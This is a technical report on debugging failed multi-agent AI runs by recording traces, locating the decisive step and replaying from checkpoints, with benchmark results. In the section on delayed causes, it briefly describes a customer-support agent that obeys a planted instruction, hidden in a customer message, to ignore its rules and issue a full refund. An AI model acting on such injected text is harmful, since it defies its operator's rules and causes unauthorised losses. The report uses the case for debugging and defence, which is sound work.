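# Debugging multi-agent AI runs after they fail: inspecting, editing and replaying the record

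## What a multi-agent run is and what debugging it afterwards involves

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that work together on one task. Each one, called an agent, has its own instructions, memory and tools, such as a web browser or a terminal that runs code. An agent works in a loop of reading its input, acting and looking at the result. Agents coordinate through messages, mostly in plain English. A run is one execution of the system on one task, from the request until the system gives a final answer or stops. A trace is the record of a run, and contains the messages, model inputs and outputs, and tool calls with their results, in order. A step is one recorded action by one agent.

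When the team gets the task wrong, debugging the run means working out why from the trace and then testing that explanation. This is usually done by returning the team to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue.

A failure here is a run that executes without interruption but ends in a wrong or unsatisfactory result. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of debugging, uses the word this way. The developer has no error message or line number to start from. They know the result is bad because it doesn't match a benchmark's answer or because a user clicked thumbs-down. Otherwise they have only a long transcript, in which much of the agents' work may look sensible.

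### Magentic-One and the Yankees question

Magentic-One is an open-source team from Microsoft Research, and several of the main studies of agent debugging use it as their test subject. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe its five members. The Orchestrator plans the task and gives the others their instructions. The WebSurfer operates a browser, the FileSurfer opens and reads local files, the Coder writes programs and the ComputerTerminal runs them. (The ComputerTerminal is an agent only by courtesy, since it executes whatever code it receives and has no language model inside.)

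The Orchestrator keeps two working documents. Its task ledger holds the facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to derive, educated guesses, and a step-by-step plan that assigns work to the team. The plan is a guide that agents don't have to follow exactly. Before each instruction, the Orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, who should act next, and what instruction to give. It increments a counter when it sees signs of looping or stalling. Once the counter passes a threshold (two, in the 2024 experiments), the Orchestrator reflects on what may have gone wrong, revises the plan and starts again, and every agent clears its context. When the Orchestrator judges the task complete, or the team hits a limit on time or attempts, it reviews the transcript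 and reports a final answer or its best guess. The best guess matters for debugging because a team that has found nothing useful can still report something that looks like an answer.

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the paper that introduced a message-editing tool called AGDebugger, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked this team which Yankee drew the most walks in the 1977 regular season and how many at bats he had. (A walk is a free trip to first base after four bad pitches. An at bat is a turn at the plate that counts towards the batting average, and walks don't count as at bats.) The answer is 519. Roy White led the Yankees with 75 walks and had 519 at bats, according to both the batting table in Stats Crew's *1977 New York Yankees Statistics* and Baseball-Reference. A person would sort a table like that by walks and read the top row.

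Magentic-One consistently failed at this. In the run that Epperson and colleagues analysed, the agents produced 71 messages, totalling 6,368 words, and arrived at a wrong number. The log is long partly because the WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single browser action, such as one click or one scroll. After each action, it reports back with a screenshot and a description, and the Orchestrator goes through its five questions again.

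Six people with experience of language models read the log, and Epperson and colleagues describe three of the main errors they found. The WebSurfer reached the right page but misread the table. The Orchestrator's instructions were often too general and left out necessary steps, such as sorting the table first. The agents also kept falling back on the statistics of a famous member of the 1977 team. If that was Reggie Jackson, the mistake would have been very hard to spot, because Jackson drew 74 walks, one fewer than White, in 525 at bats. Which error to fix isn't obvious from the list, because the vague instructions may have caused the misreading, and the misreading may have led the agents to fall back on the star player.

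The Yankees question comes from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a standard test set of 466 questions for general AI assistants. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and each has one short answer that a program can check by matching text. This one is at the easiest level, where a person generally needs no more than five steps. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 web tasks that are closer to errands, such as finding an early fitness class near a given address. These take a person at least several minutes of browsing, and a program can check their answers too.

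Scores on the GAIA benchmark go out of date quickly. Magentic-One scored 38% on the test questions in 2024, and a year later the best entry in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the public validation questions. Many of the failed runs that researchers have analyzed used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a team of agents would fail now. The problem of finding out why a given run failed has probably changed much less.

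### Why ordinary debugging falls short

A developer debugging an ordinary program can usually rerun it on the failing input, see the same failure, and step through the code until some variable takes a wrong value. Most of the conditions that make this method work are missing with teams of AI agents.

A second run may not fail, or may fail differently. A language model normally picks each piece of its output at random from the likely candidates, and each choice affects the next. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but this doesn't always remove it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that hosted models vary even at zero, because tiny rounding differences depend on how many requests the server is handling together, and that some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model that handled one request at a time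 with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. The web also changes between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on a GAIA question as random from run to run, since agents fetch live web results and then reason from them in several steps. Developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed said that an error might not recur on the next attempt, so they needed several attempts before they trusted a fix.

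Each agent in Magentic-One also has its own state, including its conversation history, the page open in its browser and how far down it has scrolled. Agents can log "thoughts" that they never send to anyone. All of this can affect what an agent does next, but a transcript of the conversation may contain little of it. Ma and colleagues wanted to replay failures that other researchers had published, but message logs alone were not enough, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step.

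A mistake can also occur earlier in the run than its effect. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent retrieves the order, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a courteous message. The harm happens at the refund call, but that call only carries out a decision made one step earlier. In a team with an Orchestrator, the gap can be much wider. Suppose a guess about a famous player had gone into the task ledger at the start of the Yankees run. The Orchestrator consults that ledger each time it fills in the progress ledger, so the guess could affect an instruction forty messages later, and that instruction would be the first thing to look wrong.

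Replanning further complicates debugging. Ma and colleagues call a plan and the work that follows it a trial. One run they analyzed had four trials, which used different strategies and went wrong in different places. Some mistakes in a trace belong to a strategy that the agents later dropped, and fixing one of those might not improve the final answer.

### Naming the step responsible

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the definition that much later work has started from. It uses Z(τ), which is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* of a failed run is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one changes Z from 1 to 0, with the earlier steps left alone and the later ones allowed to adjust. If a run contains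 several decisive mistakes, the earliest is the decisive step.

The same paper introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 agent systems on GAIA and AssistantBench tasks. One of the systems is Magentic-One, and an algorithm generated the rest. Each entry names the agent responsible and the decisive step, with a reason in plain language. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, a little under half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models did worse at the same job, and the best method in the paper picked the right step 14.2% of the time.

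Reading the trace can't settle the matter, because the definition depends on what would have happened in a corrected run that never took place. The annotators judged this from the logs and argued until they agreed. The definition also assumes that later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", but a real team that carries on from a corrected step may make a new mistake. Ma and colleagues therefore treat any attribution from a log as an untested hypothesis, and they propose testing it by making the correction and seeing what the team then does.

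### Older methods behind this one

Debugging from a recorded execution is much older than language models. Record-and-replay debuggers are meant for bugs that are hard to reproduce. A well-known one is rr, which O'Callahan and colleagues described in *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (2017). It records what reaches a program from outside, such as the results of its requests to the operating system and the timing of interruptions, and supplies the same values on replay. Everything else in the program is deterministic, so the bug comes back every time. Shah applies this approach to agents. The surrounding code can run again, but the model call is the one input that nobody can make deterministic, so the debugger records its output. Epperson and colleagues point to another forerunner, TurKit, a 2010 system for programs that pay people online to do small jobs. A TurKit program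 could crash and run again without paying for the same answers twice.

Delta debugging supplies the other half, deliberate change. Zeller and Hildebrandt's *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) describes an algorithm that takes an input that makes a program fail, removes parts of it, and reruns the program on the rest, cutting further as long as the failure persists. In the paper's case study, a web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced those to three. It can also compare a failing input with a passing one and narrow down the difference that causes the failure.

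This works well when a test gives the same result every time. But a test involving agents can give different results from one run to the next, so a failure that disappears after a change might have disappeared without it.

### The order of the work

For an agent team the work goes in this order: record, locate, restore, edit, continue, compare.

Recording happens while the team runs, before anyone knows whether it will fail. The record has to include the trace and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the system's state at particular points, because without checkpoints there is no earlier state to return to. After a failure, a diagnoser (a person or a model) reads the trace and proposes where the run went wrong and how to correct it. In the Yankees run, the diagnoser might suspect an instruction that asks the WebSurfer for the player with the most walks but doesn't mention sorting the table.

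The developer then restores the checkpoint from just before that step. The part of the run before it, the prefix, stays as it was. The edit, or intervention, is a deliberate change at that one step, in this case a more explicit instruction. The team then continues live, with new model outputs and real tool calls, and what it produces is the continuation. Restoring a prefix and continuing from it is called a replay, a looser use of the word than in rr, which reproduces the whole execution exactly. A full rerun starts the task again from the request and holds nothing fixed. Replay can save a lot of waiting. Fourney and colleagues say a Magentic-One task takes tens of minutes and costs perhaps several dollars, and the developers in Epperson's interviews said that trouble often starts midway through.

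Comparing is the step where a developer can most easily draw the wrong conclusion. If the edited continuation ends in 519, the edit may have repaired the run, or the team may have reached 519 by chance. So the developer also needs a no-change replay, which starts from the same step and keeps the original action, and needs to repeat both versions. If four out of ten unedited continuations reach 519 and five out of ten edited ones do, there is little evidence that the edit helped. Magentic-One's consistent failure on the Yankees question is a poor baseline for this comparison because those failures were full runs. A team that resumes with the right batting table already open might do better than one that starts from the request, even without an edit.

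## Recording enough of a run to explain its failure

Developers usually can't recover information that wasn't recorded during a run, and the models' inputs are easy to leave out. A message log contains what each agent wrote, but it may not contain the prompt, history and page content that the agent's model received beforehand.

### One step, field by field

Here is an invented record of one step from a run on the Yankees question. Most of the field names come from TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs that Chen, Wang and colleagues built for research on failure attribution (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026).

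```
{
  "step_id": 31,
  "agent_name": "WebSurfer",
  "input_context": {
    "system_prompt": "You control a web browser. Take one action, then report.",
    "history": ["msg_01", "msg_02", "...", "msg_30"],
    "instruction": "Find the player with the most walks and report his at bats."
  },
  "model_settings": {"model": "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", "temperature": 0.3},
  "tool_logs": {
    "tool_name": "scroll_down",
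    "input_arguments": {"pages": 1},
    "outputs": "Batting table, sorted by surname. Visible rows: Blair to Munson.",
    "execution_status": "success"
  },
  "output_content": "Reggie Jackson has the most walks (74), with 525 at bats.",
  "checkpoint": "state_031"
}
```

The report in the output field is wrong, because Roy White drew 75 walks. The tool result suggests that the agent answered correctly from the rows it could see. The table was in alphabetical order and the window stopped at Munson, so the agent never saw White's row, and Jackson did have the most walks of the players on the screen. A sensible thing to change is therefore the instruction, which should have told the agent to sort the table first. A developer who saw only the report might have guessed instead that the agent misread the table or fell back on a famous name.

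The input field must contain everything the model received at that step, including any text the surrounding program inserted. Chen and colleagues point out that a list of outputs without these inputs shows only the order of events. Suppose the Orchestrator knew that the table needed sorting. The developer can't tell from the outputs whether the WebSurfer ignored this information or never received it, and the two cases need different repairs.

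For each tool call, the record needs to include the arguments, the raw result and whether the call succeeded. An agent's description of the result is a poor substitute, since the mistake that caused the failure may be in that description.

For the run as a whole, TraceElephant stores the task, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. The design matters because it shows which agent was supposed to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check facts, Chen and colleagues blame the checker for letting it through. A developer who doesn't know the system had a checker would probably blame the agent that invented the fact.

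The order of events can be hard to record. Chen and colleagues number the steps and assume that only one component acts at a time, which suits Magentic-One. If agents work in parallel, the record also needs start and finish times, and which messages had reached each agent when it acted. Even when agents take turns, a step number is hard to interpret unless the record states how steps are counted. Who&When splits the Orchestrator's reasoning and its choice of the next speaker into separate steps, so its Magentic-One logs run to almost 80 steps, although the average run made only 28.8 model calls.

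### A trace to read and a trace to replay

A trace can explain a failure to a reader but lack the state a program needs to replay it. The invented record shows which rows were on the screen, but a program can't resume from that description. It needs the browser on the same page at the same scroll position, and the Orchestrator's ledgers and stall counter restored to the values they had at that point. The checkpoint field points to a saved copy of this state.

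Ma and colleagues had to collect new runs to get this kind of state, including the browsing history and the earlier messages sent to the models. For the mathematics part of their study, they ran all 2,400 problems and got 214 failures to debug. They also found that adding checkpoints to an existing framework takes considerable engineering. Because a new run may fail differently, an expert's label on the old log may not apply to it.

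### What the missing fields cost

TraceElephant lets researchers measure how much worse a diagnoser performs when parts of the trace are missing. It contains 380 runs of three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Magentic-One produced 91 of the failures, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85, all on GAIA and AssistantBench questions. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. Its failure labels name a functional part of the system, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent.

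Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. They worked alone first, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Before discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.667, so the step labels depend quite heavily on the discussion.

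Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Who&When. They look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Read strictly, this definition would almost never apply to a system that picks its outputs at random, since some lucky continuation might still succeed. In practice, the annotators had to judge whether the agents still had a realistic chance of catching the mistake. Scores on the two collections are therefore only roughly comparable.

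Chen and colleagues compared five ways of using a language model as the diagnoser, with GPT-4o in the main experiments:

- All at once puts the whole trace into one prompt.
- Step by step reveals the trace gradually and asks at each step whether the failure began there.
- Binary search asks which part of the trace contains the mistake, and halves the range until one step remains.
- Static agentic gives the model tools to list all the outputs and then open the input and output of any step it chooses.
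- Dynamic agentic starts from the static agentic method's suspects and adds replay.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Static agentic | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Dynamic agentic | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

In the first two columns of figures, the diagnoser also had the task's correct answer or, for SWE-Agent, the test results. Developers have this information when they work on a benchmark, but often lack it when they have only a user's complaint. The last column is closer to the second case.

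Chen and colleagues then removed fields from the traces and ran the static agentic method again:

| What the diagnoser could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata (configuration and design) | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's main figures for this experiment, 76% for steps and 22% for agents, are relative gains. With the full trace, accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.30 for steps and from 0.54 to 0.66 for agents. One passage mistakenly calls these figures drops in accuracy, but the drops from the full trace are about 43% and 18%. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information than finding the agent. That is true in relative terms, but the losses in percentage points are nearly the same, 13 for steps and 12 for agents.

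Removing inputs alone accounts for 11 of the 13 points lost in step accuracy. The all-at-once method's step accuracy falls similarly, from 28% to 16%, when both inputs and metadata are missing. That is not far above the 12.5% to 13.5% that the same model scored on Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, so some of the poor performance on Who&When is probably due to what its logs leave out. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

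Even with full traces, the diagnoser picks the wrong step roughly 70% of the time. Early mistakes are especially hard to find. On Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for decisive steps early in the run, 19% in the middle and 52% late, and this system's decisive steps cluster near the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may have no visible effect until later work fails. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the stronger models in their comparison, which included none from the current generation.

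The dynamic agentic method adds replay, but this raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers in 220. For each of up to three suspect steps, the model guesses what the step would have produced without the mistake. The method then reruns the system to that point, changes the step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps fit the guess. The paper describes the gain as a 10% improvement, which is again relative. With 220 traces, the sampling error on a score near 30% is about three points, roughly the size of the gain, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because both methods were scored on the same traces.

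It is also a limited test of replay, because the method never lets the team finish the task. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because even a good correction often didn't rescue the whole run and longer continuations varied for unrelated reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a developer could learn by running corrected continuations to the end.

### Where to attach the recorder

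One place to record is between the agents and the model. Chen and colleagues route every model request through a small program that saves the request, forwards it to the model, saves the response and passes it back. The record contains exactly what the model received, along with settings such as temperature. Because the agents' code doesn't change, the same recorder could work on three quite different systems.

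The intermediary records only what passes through a model call. Magentic-One's ComputerTerminal has no model, so its result is recorded only if a later prompt includes it. The recorded requests also may not identify the agent that sent them. Chen and colleagues recovered the agents' names afterwards by matching patterns in the text. This works when messages carry a label such as "Planner" but could fail when they don't.

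The other place is inside the agent framework, the library that runs the agents and passes messages between them. Many frameworks let a developer attach functions, known as hooks, that run when an agent starts, calls a tool or hands over to another agent. Hooks can record the agent's identity and internal state directly, but they take more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this work as finding suitable extension points, mapping the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

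A developer who intends to replay runs will probably want both, with the intermediary saving exact model inputs and the hooks saving state.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation with named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardizes the attribute names for model calls and tool calls, so that different monitoring products can read the same trace. The names cover most fields in the invented record: input messages, system instructions, output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results. The conventions also have separate names for the model requested and the model that responded, which helps if a provider changes the model behind a name.

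All the content fields are optional, and OpenTelemetry recommends leaving them off by default. The default trace holds less than even the least complete version in the TraceElephant experiment, which included the outputs. It can show that the WebSurfer made thirty model calls, how long each took and how many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) each used, but not what the agent read or wrote. A developer who wants to debug failures has to turn on content capture before the run.

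The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21. On December 4, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so attribute names can change. It advised developers to pin the version of their recording software. Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry for agents anyway. Anthropic, for example, added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform in October as a public beta, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

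### Storage and privacy

Full inputs take up a lot of space because each model call usually repeats the conversation so far. The Yankees log had 71 messages and 6,368 words. If the recorder saved all earlier messages again at every step, the inputs would total roughly 220,000 words, about 35 times the length of the log, excluding screenshots. A recorder can avoid most of this repetition by saving each message once and listing, for each step, which messages the model received and in what order. The history field in the invented record works this way.

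Truncating long messages also saves space, and OpenTelemetry allows it, but it can mislead a developer. If the recorder keeps only the first thousand words of a web page, the record looks as though the agent never saw the rest. The recorder should at least mark where it cut the text.

For production systems, where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the span. A company can then let engineers see timings and errors but not customers' messages. Separate storage can also preserve the content of runs whose traces are discarded. Busy systems often keep only a fraction of their traces and may choose which ones at the start of an operation, before anyone can know that the run will fail. OpenTelemetry recommends running the function that uploads content whether or not the system keeps the span.

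Chen and colleagues avoided most of the privacy problem by using public tasks and a browser with no personal profile or cookies. They also filtered out local file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected each trace by hand before releasing it. A company debugging real customers' runs can't choose its data, and removing sensitive text can also remove the explanation for a failure. In Shah's example of the customer-support agent, the instruction that caused the refund was inside the customer's message. If the company had blanked out customer messages, the trace would show an agent issuing a full refund for no apparent reason.

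## Finding the steps that may have caused the failure

Once the developer has a trace, they have to decide which steps are worth testing. Reading the trace can't prove that a step caused the failure, so this stage should produce a shortlist of suspected steps. Each entry needs the agent, the step, the reason for suspecting it and a rough idea of the correction.

For the invented Yankees record, the shortlist might have three entries. The Orchestrator's instruction didn't say to sort the table. At step 31, the WebSurfer reported the leader among the visible rows as the leader of the whole table. If the Orchestrator then accepted 525 at bats without requesting the rows below Munson's, that is the third entry. Correcting any one of these steps might have made the run succeed.

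A shortlist also helps when the first guess is wrong, and many traces contain several errors. TRAIL is a collection of 143 agent traces in which people marked the errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, counted more than one marked error in 81% of them, with an average of about four.

### Reading a long trace

Some tools shorten the trace for the reader. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses three agents. The first agent rewrites the trace as a table with columns for what the agent thought, what it did and what came back, and shortens any entry that is too long. The second scores the run out of 100, separates the main error from lesser ones, and suggests a root cause and a fix. The third counts the errors across many runs and writes a report, with the shortened traces attached.

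Yang and colleagues tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs from web research, customer service and coding tasks. Six experts on agents rated the reports without knowing which system had written them. TraceSIR's reports scored about 10 points out of 100 higher than those from Claude Code, a general coding agent, when both used the same model. Switching the model from GLM-5 to Claude 4.6 made about twice as much difference, adding roughly 22 points to either system. The raters judged whether the error analysis looked correct and well supported, but the study had no labelled steps to check it against. The results are therefore decent evidence that experts find the reports useful, but they only weakly support the claim that TraceSIR identifies the right step.

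Shortening the record can also remove the clue to what went wrong. In the Yankees record, that clue is that the visible rows ran from Blair to Munson in a table sorted by surname. The summary "the batting table appeared" would be accurate but would omit the reason for the mistake. Summaries should keep the original step numbers so that the developer can open the full record of any step that looks suspicious.

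Search tools are useful when a developer has many transcripts and already suspects a particular problem. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets a user search a collection of runs for a behavior described in plain language. For the Yankees failure, a developer might search for other runs in which the WebSurfer answered from part of a table. If there are many, the cause is more likely to be the instruction template than a chance error in one report.

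### How a model proposes a step

The simplest way to look for the mistake is to prompt a language model to find it. Chen and colleagues tried the three basic methods on TraceElephant. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once, so it can use the consequences of every step as evidence, but it has to find one mistake in a very long text. In the second, the model goes step by step and has to judge each action before it sees what followed, so it is likely to pass a bad plan that sounds sensible. The third is binary search, which needs only seven queries for a trace of 128 steps, but a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the mistake.

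**Dependency graphs** record which earlier steps each step took information from. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a system that works backward from the final answer. On the Yankees run, it would start at the wrong number, trace it to the WebSurfer's report, and link that report to the Orchestrator's instruction. A model would then go through those steps in order and mark where an error entered, where later steps passed it on, and where an agent corrected it.

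EMFA also runs a separate search for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. Each of the two searches adds at most two suspect steps to the shortlist. A model then judges which of these steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Liao and colleagues call this counterfactual verification, but the model judges only from the log, without rerunning anything.

Both searches contribute. Without the loop search, the share of correct steps fell from 50% to 33% on Who&When's algorithm-generated teams but hardly changed on Magentic-One. Without the dependency search, the share fell to 13% on the generated teams and 2% on Magentic-One.

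**Rule checks** look for actions that break a stated condition. AgentRx, which Barke, Goyal and colleagues published in 2026, writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy, checks the steps against them, and gives the list of violations to a model that picks the step that may have caused the failure. A condition that a file must exist before an agent tries to open it, for example, would catch an error that Ma and colleagues noted in three Who&When runs, where the Orchestrator sent the FileSurfer to open a PDF that the WebSurfer had apparently never downloaded. Catching the Yankees mistake would require somebody to think of a rule about unsorted tables, because every action in that run was valid.

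**Trained locators** learn which patterns in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the trace, go with a faulty step, instead of asking a model for an opinion. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that the raw activations mostly don't separate the faulty step from the others, because it tends to look much like its neighbors. Their method therefore trains a second, smaller network on 1,496 failed runs with labelled steps and 1,044 successful runs. One of its inputs is how far each step departs from the average step in a successful run.

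Labelled steps are expensive, and Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, try to manage without them. Their method, SOAP, needs a set of runs that are known to have failed, but not where. It works in three stages:

1. An open-weight model reads each step in context, and SOAP averages its activations over that step into one long list of numbers.
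2. SOAP finds the main directions in which these lists vary across the failed runs. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behavior. A step gets a high suspicion score if little of its list lies along a chosen group of them.
3. SOAP passes suspicion back to earlier steps. The new score of step *i* is S(*i*) + γB(*i*). Here S(*i*) is the step's own score, B(*i*) is a weighted average of the scores of later steps that drew on it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights come from the model's attention, which measures how much it used each earlier step when reading a later one.

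The third stage passes suspicion back to earlier steps because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the later steps were spent on failed attempts to recover. A method that scored each step alone would tend to flag those attempts instead of the click. Passing suspicion back raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the generated teams, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on Magentic-One.

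SOAP takes under a second per run, compared with about 24 seconds for CHIEF, an earlier method that has a model build a causal graph. It also ranks every step, so developers can use it to make a shortlist. But its output includes no explanation, so the developer still has to read the step and work out what to change. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used labelled runs to choose settings such as γ, so the method isn't entirely label-free.

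### Scores on Who&When, 2025 to late 2026

Who&When has two parts of very different difficulty. The 58 Magentic-One failures average about 52 steps and have up to 130, while the 126 failures from algorithm-generated teams have at most ten. The original paper's 14.2% is an overall figure; on the separate parts, the best of its methods found the right step about 9% of the time for Magentic-One and 25% for the generated teams. Later in 2025, a specially trained model called AgenTracer reached 21% and 37%, according to Liao and colleagues.

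Part of the original methods' problem was counting. Ma and colleagues reran the whole-trace prompt with GPT-4o and noticed that some answers named a step beyond the end of the log. This happened in 14% of the Magentic-One cases and 21% of the others. They then made two small changes to the prompt:

| Whole-trace prompt | Magentic-One | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 6% | 15% |
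| GPT-4o, with numbered steps | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, with numbers and the annotators' guidance | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-5, with numbers and guidance | 24% | 46% |

Most of the improvement came from the step numbers. The guidance, a short reminder of the rules the human annotators followed, helped a little on Magentic-One and seems to have hurt on the generated teams. The prompts in the table included the task's correct answer, though Ma and colleagues say results without it were similar.

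By late 2026, the leading methods scored about a third on Magentic-One and about half on the generated teams when they weren't given the correct answer. Liao and colleagues report 32.8% and 50.0% with GPT-4o, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report 34.5% and 47.6% with a much smaller model. Jin and colleagues report beating their strongest competitor by 9.2 and 5.7 points. On the long Magentic-One runs, these methods score roughly ten points higher than a numbered prompt. On the short runs, they score only slightly higher than GPT-5 did with numbers and guidance.

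Their ranking is not very meaningful. EMFA's 3.45-point lead over CHIEF on Magentic-One is a difference of two runs out of 58. CHIEF's published results also vary widely. Liao and colleagues list it at 29.3% and 45.6%, but it scored 14.9% and 25.9% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran its code with GPT-4o. A newer model doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. EMFA did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts suit GPT-4o.

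### Uncertain labels

These scores measure agreement with the Who&When annotators, who had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. In that case, they were told to "decide one single agent in your mind", according to the instructions that Ma and colleagues reproduce. If several agents made mistakes, the annotators had to pick the agent with the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. This can produce a different answer from the formal definition, which is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run.

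Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the failures on GAIA questions and judged the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons for the uncertainty, and more than one applies in some cases.

Nine runs contained several trials. In the run with four, the annotators blamed step 32 in the first trial, where the WebSurfer was told to scroll to the bottom of a page but didn't. The agents then switched to a calendar, where they got stuck, and later tried to guess the page's address. Correcting step 32 might have made the run succeed, but so might a better step in the calendar.

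In five cases, two agents shared the fault. During the calendar attempt in the same run, the Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click a control that didn't exist, and the WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Choosing which agent to blame is fairly arbitrary.

In seven cases, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. According to their notes, at least six of these runs stopped when the model provider's content filter rejected a request, and another reached its round limit after the agents had identified the right item and almost finished. It isn't obvious that any agent's early mistake caused those outcomes.

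Both models matched the annotators' labels less often when the labels were uncertain. On the 15 cases with firmer labels, GPT-4o's answers matched 44% of the time and GPT-5's 53%. On the 14 uncertain cases, the figures were 24% and 7%. (A sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite pattern, but this is probably a slip, since the main text's argument depends on agreement being lower for uncertain labels.) The samples are tiny, and the review of the labels grew out of comparing them with model answers, so a mismatch may itself have made a label look doubtful. Still, a diagnoser whose answer differs from a Who&When label is not necessarily wrong, and may have found another step that is just as worth testing.

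### What position alone can achieve

A diagnoser can also score well without reading anything, if the labelled steps tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction for this. They score three rules that ignore the content of a run, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. They then report how far a diagnoser beats the best of them:

gain = diagnoser's accuracy − accuracy of the best position-only rule

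Suppose a collection has ten failed runs, and the labelled step is the last one in six of them. Always naming the last step scores 60%. A diagnoser that scores 70% gains 10 points over that rule, which is one run. In a second collection, the labels are scattered and the best rule based only on a step's position scores 10%, so a diagnoser that scores 40% gains 30 points. The second diagnoser is less accurate, but its result is much better evidence that it reads the trace. To be fair to the diagnoser, Naagarajan and Streif choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half.

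The paper's own data, from τ-bench, are an extreme case. In τ-bench, a single agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, and success depends on the final state of a database. On three sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the diagnosers tested did better on any set.

The last-step rule was more accurate for these agents because they mostly fail by giving up. In one run, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the reservation change that the task required. No action had ruined the task, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is by definition at or near the end. With a different agent, which more often made harmful changes to the database, the rule was right only 15% of the time.

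They then counted the failures that contain a step that made success impossible. This check is simpler than the replays in the rest of this report because the agent doesn't continue. A program restores the database to its state after each step and applies the benchmark's correct changes. The first step after which those changes can no longer produce the right final state is the one that made success impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, including 56 of the 154 airline failures and 10 of the 442 shop failures.

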